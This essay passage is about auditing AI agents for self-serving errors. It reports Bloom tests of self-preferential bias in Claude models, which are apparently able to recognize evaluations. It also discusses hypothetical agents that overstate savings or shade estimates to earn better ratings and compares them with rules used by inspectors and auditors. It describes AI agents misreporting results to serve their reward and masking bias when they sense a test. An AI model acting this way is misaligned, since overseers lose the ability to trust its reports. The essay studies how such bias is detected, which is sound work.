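Bloom is Anthropic's open-source tool for measuring how often a model shows a given behavior. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models for *self-preferential bias*. They define this as knowingly choosing an option that favors oneself when one is supposed to be a neutral judge.

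A researcher using Bloom writes a description of the behavior. Other models then work out what to look for, invent situations that might bring the behavior out, play the user in each one and score the resulting conversation from 1 to 10. In a typical situation, the model under test sees several about equally good abstracts for a research paper, is told that it wrote one of them, and has to choose the best. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7.

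In a case study of four Claude models, the researchers generated three sets of 50 conversations for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preference, and the ranking of all four matched the one in Sonnet 4.5's system card. Sonnet 4.5 still showed the least self-preference in nearly every variation they tried, but the order of the other three was less stable. It changed considerably when the model running the test did more or less reasoning. Agreement among the rankings at four levels of reasoning was only 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

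The researchers also let Sonnet 4 reason for longer before choosing. Its bias fell, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. It didn't start choosing evenly among the options. Declining is better than choosing itself, but it doesn't show that the model's judgment had become fair.

Bloom's figure doesn't measure interest-following bias in the sense of the glove example. If two abstracts are equally good, a fair judge will choose its own half the time, and each of those choices could look biased in isolation. Sonnet 4.5's system card used a more suitable measure with a built-in baseline, the change in how often a model chooses an option when the option carries the model's name.

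Another difficulty is that Claude Opus 4.1 ran the tests and was also one of the four models tested, so it was judging its own conversations for self-preference. Across 40 conversations covering a range of behaviors, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' scores. This suggests that it was generally accurate, but doesn't rule out some leniency toward itself.

Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is a poor choice when an experiment must change exactly one word between cases, because it normally generates new conversations each time. A reversal is such an experiment, but an auditor could still run one with Bloom by setting it to use identical prompts for single questions.

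### Familiar style and the author's name

A model may favor its own text because that text is easy for it to predict. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced self-preference to this cause, finding that language models tended to give higher scores to text they could easily predict. They also cite research showing that models favor text from closely related models, perhaps because they share habits of style.

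An auditor can separate style from interest by changing which text the model is told it wrote, without changing the texts. Suppose a model compares abstracts A and B. It chooses A 70 percent of the time when told it wrote A, and 40 percent of the time when told it wrote B. The average, 55 percent, reflects the model's preference for A itself, including any familiar style. The attribution shifts the choice by 15 points in either direction. If the model really wrote A and A is no better than B, the 5 points above an even split could come from familiarity.

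This works only if the model believes the authorship label. It might recognize A's style as its own and ignore a label that credits it with B. The auditor can avoid this conflict by using two abstracts that other people wrote, so that neither has a familiar style.

### Stakes that the model doesn't believe

An agent whose error doesn't follow its interest may not have believed what the hospital told it about that interest. A promise of a better rating is only text in a prompt, and the model may have read thousands of similar promises that led to nothing. Gupta and colleagues concede that their tool, which simulates users and the results of actions, can't capture behavior that depends on real consequences.

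Research on authorship shows that the way a stake is presented affects whether a model favors itself. In the self-grading experiments, telling a model that it had written something barely changed its rating, but placing the action in its own earlier reply changed the rating a great deal. In the Claude tests, attaching a name to one of several options was enough to produce self-preference. The tasks differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ, but an auditor shouldn't assume that stating an interest will affect the model's behavior.

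The auditor can check the test on an agent known to follow its interest, such as a copy of the purchasing agent instructed to get the best possible rating. If the same reversal doesn't move even this copy's forecasts, the test is too weak to clear any agent. Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom in a similar way. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviors, and the scores rose for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so.

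### Agents that recognize the test

An agent that realizes it is being tested can look honest by giving the same forecast under both ratings. A reversal is easier to recognize as a test than most, because someone has to tell the agent what it stands to gain.

In Bloom's main tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked that they were probably being evaluated. Sonnet 4.5 was also the least self-preferring model in the case study. When the researchers removed its conversations that seemed to show such awareness or that were unrealistic or invalid, its measured bias rose slightly. Awareness may therefore have hidden some of the bias, though probably not most of it. An agent can also notice a test without saying so, and removing conversations can't correct for that.

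One way around this is to compare jobs where the agent's interest already differs, such as writing code, where finding few faults looks like success, and security review, where finding many does. Nobody then has to tell the agent how it will be rated. But the jobs are different tasks, and the model may have learned them from different examples. Its fixed bias could therefore differ between them, so an auditor couldn't cancel it by subtracting one result from the other.

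### Biases from an interest that never changed

A reversal also fails to catch the third delivery agent, which learned to quote low because its training rewarded short quotes. If the hospital announces that the longest quote will win, this agent may still quote 8 days, just like the agent with old records. Low quotes always served its interest in training, so it learned to quote low out of habit and never learned to check which quote would win. The calculation would attribute the whole error to fixed bias and clear the agent, even though the agent learned the error only because it served the proxy goal.

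A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If an agent's errors change direction when its interest does, an old price list or a rough value of π can't explain the change. If the errors don't change direction, the agent may be honest, or it may have been trained so consistently in one direction that it doesn't react to the reversal.

To catch the habit, a developer has to reverse the reward during training. It could train two copies of the agent on the same orders, rewarding the first for short quotes and the second for long ones, and then give both the same new orders with no contract at stake. If the first copy quotes 8 days and the second 12, the reward produced the error. Howe and Carroll came close to this design when they trained one model on safe choices and another on risky ones. Training two copies costs far more than editing a prompt, and a hospital that rents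 its agent from a developer won't normally have access to the training process.

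## What inspectors, auditors and regulators infer from one-sided errors

A hospital that rents an AI agent can't retrain it and usually can't look inside it. Similarly, trade inspectors and financial auditors often see the weights of goods, prices and estimates but not the motives behind them. Some of their rules already depend on whom the errors favor. Most of these rules lead to a correction or a closer look, whereas the AI criterion directly classifies the agent as incompetent or misaligned.

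### Scales and pumps that favor their owners

In the United States, Handbook 44, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), contains a model code for commercial scales, fuel pumps and similar devices. Under user requirement G-UR.4.1, a business must keep its devices in proper working order. The devices at one location fail this requirement if inspectors find that they are predominantly "in error in a direction favorable to the device user", meaning the business.

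The handbook also sets tolerances, which limit how far off a single device may be, but G-UR.4.1 has no minimum size of error. If all ten pumps at a filling station deliver slightly too little fuel, each could be within its tolerance and pass its own test, but the station would still fail under G-UR.4.1 because all ten errors favor it.

The rule applies to all of a business's equipment together and to each type separately. If nine of ten pumps and one of ten scales favor a shop, its equipment looks balanced overall, but the pumps alone fail the rule. An auditor of an AI agent should also check each kind of task separately. Dividing the tasks too finely can mislead, though, since even Hanson's honestly calibrated agent looks biased to someone who examines only its glove orders.

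G-UR.4.1 doesn't mention intent, so an owner who tampers with a scale and one who never checks it can both break the rule. The rule also doesn't specify how many devices it takes for errors to be "predominantly" favorable, so a business with only a few devices could break it by chance.

A companion rule, G-UR.4.3, requires anyone who adjusts a device to bring its errors as close to zero as practicable, so an owner can't set every pump at the profitable limit of its tolerance. The owner must also repair defective parts first, rather than adjust the device to compensate for them. Hanson's agent, by contrast, can subtract its average error without knowing the cause. NIST's stricter rule makes sense for an AI agent too. If the hospital subtracts $100 from each saving that B reports, but B's training continues to reward high reports, B may learn to add $200.

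### Overcharges and undercharges

Retail inspectors can directly compare overcharges with undercharges. NIST's *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026), part of Handbook 130, sets out how to check the price a store charges against the price it advertises. The procedure dates from 1995 and binds stores only where a state or local government adopts it. The NCWM, the national weights and measures body that adopted the procedure, reports that 26 states and 20 local jurisdictions took part in a 2024 survey based on it.

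A store normally passes if it charges the right price for at least 98 percent of the items sampled. With larger samples, inspectors also compare overcharges with undercharges. If they find at least ten errors, a ratio of 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 may indicate a systematic problem. In one of NIST's examples, an inspector checks 1,000 items and finds ten errors, nine of them overcharges. The store is 99 percent accurate, but the inspector should conclude that it has poor pricing practices or other problems.

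The procedure rounds the ratio down to a whole number, so six overcharges and four undercharges count as 1 to 1, and seven and three count as 2 to 1. If a store's ten errors fell at random, at least seven would be overcharges about 17 percent of the time, so that ratio is weak evidence. At least nine would be overcharges only about 1 percent of the time. Rounding down is too lenient for large samples. A store with 650 overcharges and 350 undercharges would still count as 1 to 1, although chance would almost never produce such a difference.

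An honest store might not even have a true ratio of one overcharge to one undercharge. An overcharge is a price above the lowest price the store has advertised or posted, and an undercharge is a price below it. Suppose an old label shows $3, a new one shows $4, and the register is equally likely to charge either. Half of the customers pay $1 too much and the rest pay the correct price, so the mix-up never produces an undercharge. An inspector would need a baseline from honest stores to know how many overcharges to expect.

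Inspectors don't have to show that an error was intentional. NIST recommends finding the cause of each error, such as a data-entry mistake, because the cause can inform enforcement decisions. Intent matters mainly as an excuse. An undercharge doesn't count if the store can show it was deliberate, for example because it lowered the price in its computer before changing the labels.

Pricing errors in either direction can lead to warnings, correction orders and more frequent inspections, but only overcharges can lead to fines or prosecution. A store therefore can't avoid a fine for overcharging some customers by undercharging others. But an AI agent could pass a test of whether its errors lean in its favor by adding errors that hurt it only slightly.

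### Estimates that are reasonable one at a time

Financial auditors deal with figures that have no exact correct value. For instance, a company has to estimate how many customers won't pay their bills, and several estimates may be reasonable. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing public companies, and its *AS 2810* covers how auditors should evaluate what they find.

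Suppose a company makes five estimates, each of which raises its profit by $1 million over the figure best supported by the evidence. All five are within a reasonable range, so ordinarily none of them counts as a misstatement. Together they add $5 million to profit. The auditor must consider whether the pattern indicates management bias and whether the combined effect makes the accounts materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

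AS 2810 doesn't require the auditor to choose a direction beforehand, so estimates that all lower profit also call for a closer look. Five independent errors, each equally likely to raise or lower profit, would all go the same way about one time in 16. That false-alarm rate is too high to justify an accusation of bias, but acceptable when the only result is further examination.

Auditors must also watch for estimates that move from one end of the reasonable range to the other. Suppose the best estimate of unpaid bills is $10 million every year. In a bad year the company estimates $8 million, which raises its profit, and in a good year it estimates $12 million, which lowers it. The errors average zero over the two years, but both make profits look steadier. An auditor who assumes that the company always wants higher profit would miss this, but would find a tilt of $2 million a year by assuming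 that it wants to stay near a target. Comparing the two years resembles the reversal test, except that the auditor has to wait for the company's interest to change, and other things may change along with it.

Two other signs of bias can appear after the auditor finds errors. Managers may correct errors that moved profit one way but not errors that moved it the other way, much as B rechecked only the deals that seemed to have saved nothing. Or they may suddenly discover new entries that offset the errors. The total may then look right only because someone went looking for errors that would cancel the others, so the auditor should find out why nobody had noticed the misstatements behind those entries earlier.

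A finding of bias is not a finding of fraud, which the PCAOB defines as an *intentional* act that makes the accounts materially wrong. If a misstatement might be intentional and its effect could be material, the auditor has to gather more evidence. Estimates that lean in one direction are a good place to look for fraud because, as an earlier PCAOB standard explained, fraudulent reporting is often done by deliberately misstating estimates. The international fraud standard, the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)*, takes effect in December 2026 and puts more emphasis on fraud when auditors assess risks.

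The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on estimates warns that auditors may also be biased, anchoring on management's figure and giving too much weight to evidence that supports it. The same could happen to someone who reads an AI agent's estimate before checking it. The hospital's auditor would do better to estimate each saving before looking at what B reported.

### Asymmetry in algorithmic decisions

The closest legal counterpart to the AI criterion is a proposal in Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or release from jail. Organizations that refuse to disclose how these systems work usually say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people "game" the system by getting a good result they don't deserve. These concerns can be legitimate, but they can also hide a system that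 serves its owner better than it serves the public.

In the article, the principal is the public and the agent is the company or public body that builds or deploys the system, not the system itself, even if it is an AI that acts on its own. Private firms can count as agents because some laws, such as those against discrimination, give them duties to the public. Automation doesn't remove the organization's interests, because people still choose the data and objectives. Amazon, for instance, built a hiring system that disadvantaged women, probably because the system learned from the company's past hiring.

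Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with an *error profile*, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for different social groups. They call a decision "positive" if it benefits the person being judged. A false positive is an undeserved benefit, such as a job interview for an unqualified applicant, and a false negative is an undeserved rejection. An organization can estimate its profile by reviewing a sample of cases more carefully. If it can't produce one for an important system, they regard that as a warning sign in itself.

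An imbalance between the two kinds of error matters most in systems of moderate quality. If both kinds are rare, an imbalance is unlikely to indicate a serious problem. A system that often makes both is already suspect, although a crude method may be good enough for a first screening. For systems between these extremes, Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to fall evenly between the two kinds, so an imbalance suggests that the organization either preferred one kind of error or didn't think about the difference.

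This expectation depends on how one counts the errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a test misjudges 10 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones. It wrongly rejects 90 people and wrongly accepts 10, a nine-to-one difference even though the error rates are equal. An auditor should compare the rates, or work out the counts an unbiased test would produce.

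### When an asymmetry is justified

An organization can answer the suspicion by giving a social justification for its one-sided errors. The article's best-known example is the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. In the article's terms, freeing a guilty person is a false positive and convicting an innocent one is a false negative. By this principle, a court that can't avoid mistakes should make about ten false positives for every false negative, because false imprisonment does so much harm. A court that made equal numbers of both mistakes would look unbiased by a simple count but would convict far too many innocent people.

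Food stamps are a less extreme case, since refusing a family that needs them probably does more harm than helping one that doesn't. An asymmetry can also be reasonable when one kind of error is harder to prevent. But an organization may also reject too many people for selfish reasons, perhaps because each acceptance costs it money or because its supervisors notice undeserved acceptances more than undeserved rejections. A lender afraid of defaults may refuse many people who would have repaid. Society might accept this for some loans but not for student loans, because education also benefits other people.

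Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a strong asymmetry to create a *rebuttable presumption* in favor of further disclosure, so the organization would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. They stress that the asymmetry isn't conclusive. Disclosure could happen in stages, starting with the error profile and perhaps ending with confidential access for an independent auditor.

This is close to the version of the criterion that excuses one-sided errors if they serve the principal. However, the organization has to justify the errors, and if it fails, it faces more scrutiny rather than a verdict about motive. This is sensible because such a justification is easy to claim and hard for an outsider to check.

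The kinds of errors an organization tolerates can also help test its excuses. Gaming produces false positives, because cases that should be rejected are accepted. If a company already tolerates many false positives but says it refuses disclosure because it fears gaming, that reason is hard to believe.

The article is less convincing about the crime-prediction program PredPol. Cofone and Strandburg cite findings that between 99.4 and 99.9 percent of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the crime. They blame incentives, since a police department will complain about a missed crime but not about a false alarm. They may be right, but a program built without that incentive would also raise many false alarms about rare events. The stronger argument is that, even at the lower rate, a missed crime would have to be about 166 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the predictions.

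### Symmetric errors can hide a lack of effort

Balanced errors don't prove that an organization acted well either. Cofone and Strandburg warn that a system with symmetric errors may still be poor because its designer didn't invest enough in it. Suppose a company's system wrongly rejects 10 percent of deserving applicants and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the others. Another month of work would have reduced both rates to 2 percent, but the company preferred to save the money. That choice was self-serving, even though the errors don't favor either side. Cofone and Strandburg worry most about such underinvestment when the people affected have little power to complain, as with welfare benefits or detention before trial.

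The AI criterion has the same weakness. If B's developer rewards it for finishing quickly, its hurried estimates may be far off but equally likely to be too high or too low. A comparison agent with equally little time would make similar errors, so B would show no more bias than the honest baseline. To detect the problem, the auditor has to treat the time B spends as a separate choice and check whether B consistently stops too soon.

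Errors that balance overall can also hide opposite imbalances between groups. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. But it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants, and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants. The article calls this *disparate asymmetry* and considers it strong evidence of a problem in the system's design. An auditor who combined the two groups could have missed this asymmetry.

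### From a warning sign to a verdict

The rules and the proposal measure different things, but none of them treats the direction of errors as proof of a bad motive.

| | What it compares | What a one-sided pattern leads to | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook 44 | Device errors for and against the business | The equipment counts as badly maintained | No |
| Price verification | Overcharges and undercharges | A finding of poor pricing practices, which can support enforcement | No |
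| AS 2810 | A company's estimates and the best-supported ones | The auditor considers bias and reassesses the risk of fraud | Only for fraud |
| Cofone and Strandburg | False positives and false negatives | The organization must justify the pattern or disclose more | No |
| The AI criterion | Tilt and the honest baseline | The agent counts as misaligned | No |

Handbook 44 comes closest to the AI criterion because it treats a pattern of one-sided errors as a violation in itself. But the violation is poor maintenance, which a business can fix without anyone deciding whether it meant to cheat. Calling an AI "misaligned" in Christiano's sense is a judgment about motive, and the criterion infers that motive from the kind of evidence inspectors use when they don't need to establish one.

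How much evidence is enough depends on what the finding will be used for. A 17 percent chance of flagging an honest store may be tolerable if the store only gets another inspection. It would be much too high if the hospital would scrap its agent as a result, or if a developer would report that its model had been working against users. The hospital could require less evidence to investigate B than to call it misaligned.

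### An agent that anyone can run again

Inspectors face fewer practical limits when they test an AI agent. Several visits to a store may turn up only ten pricing errors, but the hospital can run B on thousands of past orders. It can also change B's rating while keeping everything else the same, which no financial auditor can do with a company's managers. Chance then becomes a weak explanation for one-sided errors, although a thousand runs of the same order would reveal little about other orders.

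Intent is harder to examine in an AI system than in a company. An auditor who suspects fraud at a company may find emails, records of meetings and managers who remember why they chose a figure, but B may give a different explanation on every run. Suppose the hospital runs B on 1,000 orders and finds that it overstates savings by $100 on average. In 30 of those runs, B's written reasoning mentions its rating, and the average overstatement is $300. These look like deliberate exaggerations, but they account for only $9,000 of the $100,000 total. B still overstates savings by about $94 on average in the other 970 runs, and the rating could have affected those runs even though B's reasoning doesn't mention it.

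Looking for one intention behind all of B's reports may therefore make little sense. The reversal test comes closest to testing intent across a whole set of runs, but it does not detect habits learned from a constant reward.

The developer has records, employees and a financial interest, so an investigator can still examine the developer's intent. A regulator could treat B much as Handbook 44 treats a scale. Whoever operates B would have to correct a self-favoring pattern, without any finding about what B wanted. The regulator would consider only the intent of the people involved, for example if the developer knew about the pattern and left it in place because it helped sales.

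Unlike a scale, B might recognize an inspection. Store staff can too, and NIST already has a method for dealing with this. Inspectors following up a complaint may buy items like ordinary customers and identify themselves only after paying. If they plan to return, they don't say on which day. The hospital could similarly mix test orders with real ones, though B might still notice the difference.

Disclosure rules could provide the evidence that the reversal test lacks. Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers can disclose a system's objectives and facts about its training data even when nobody fully understands the system. If B's reports leaned toward higher savings, a regulator could require the developer to disclose what it had rewarded B for. The hospital could then learn whether B's training had favored high reports, even though the hospital could not retrain B.
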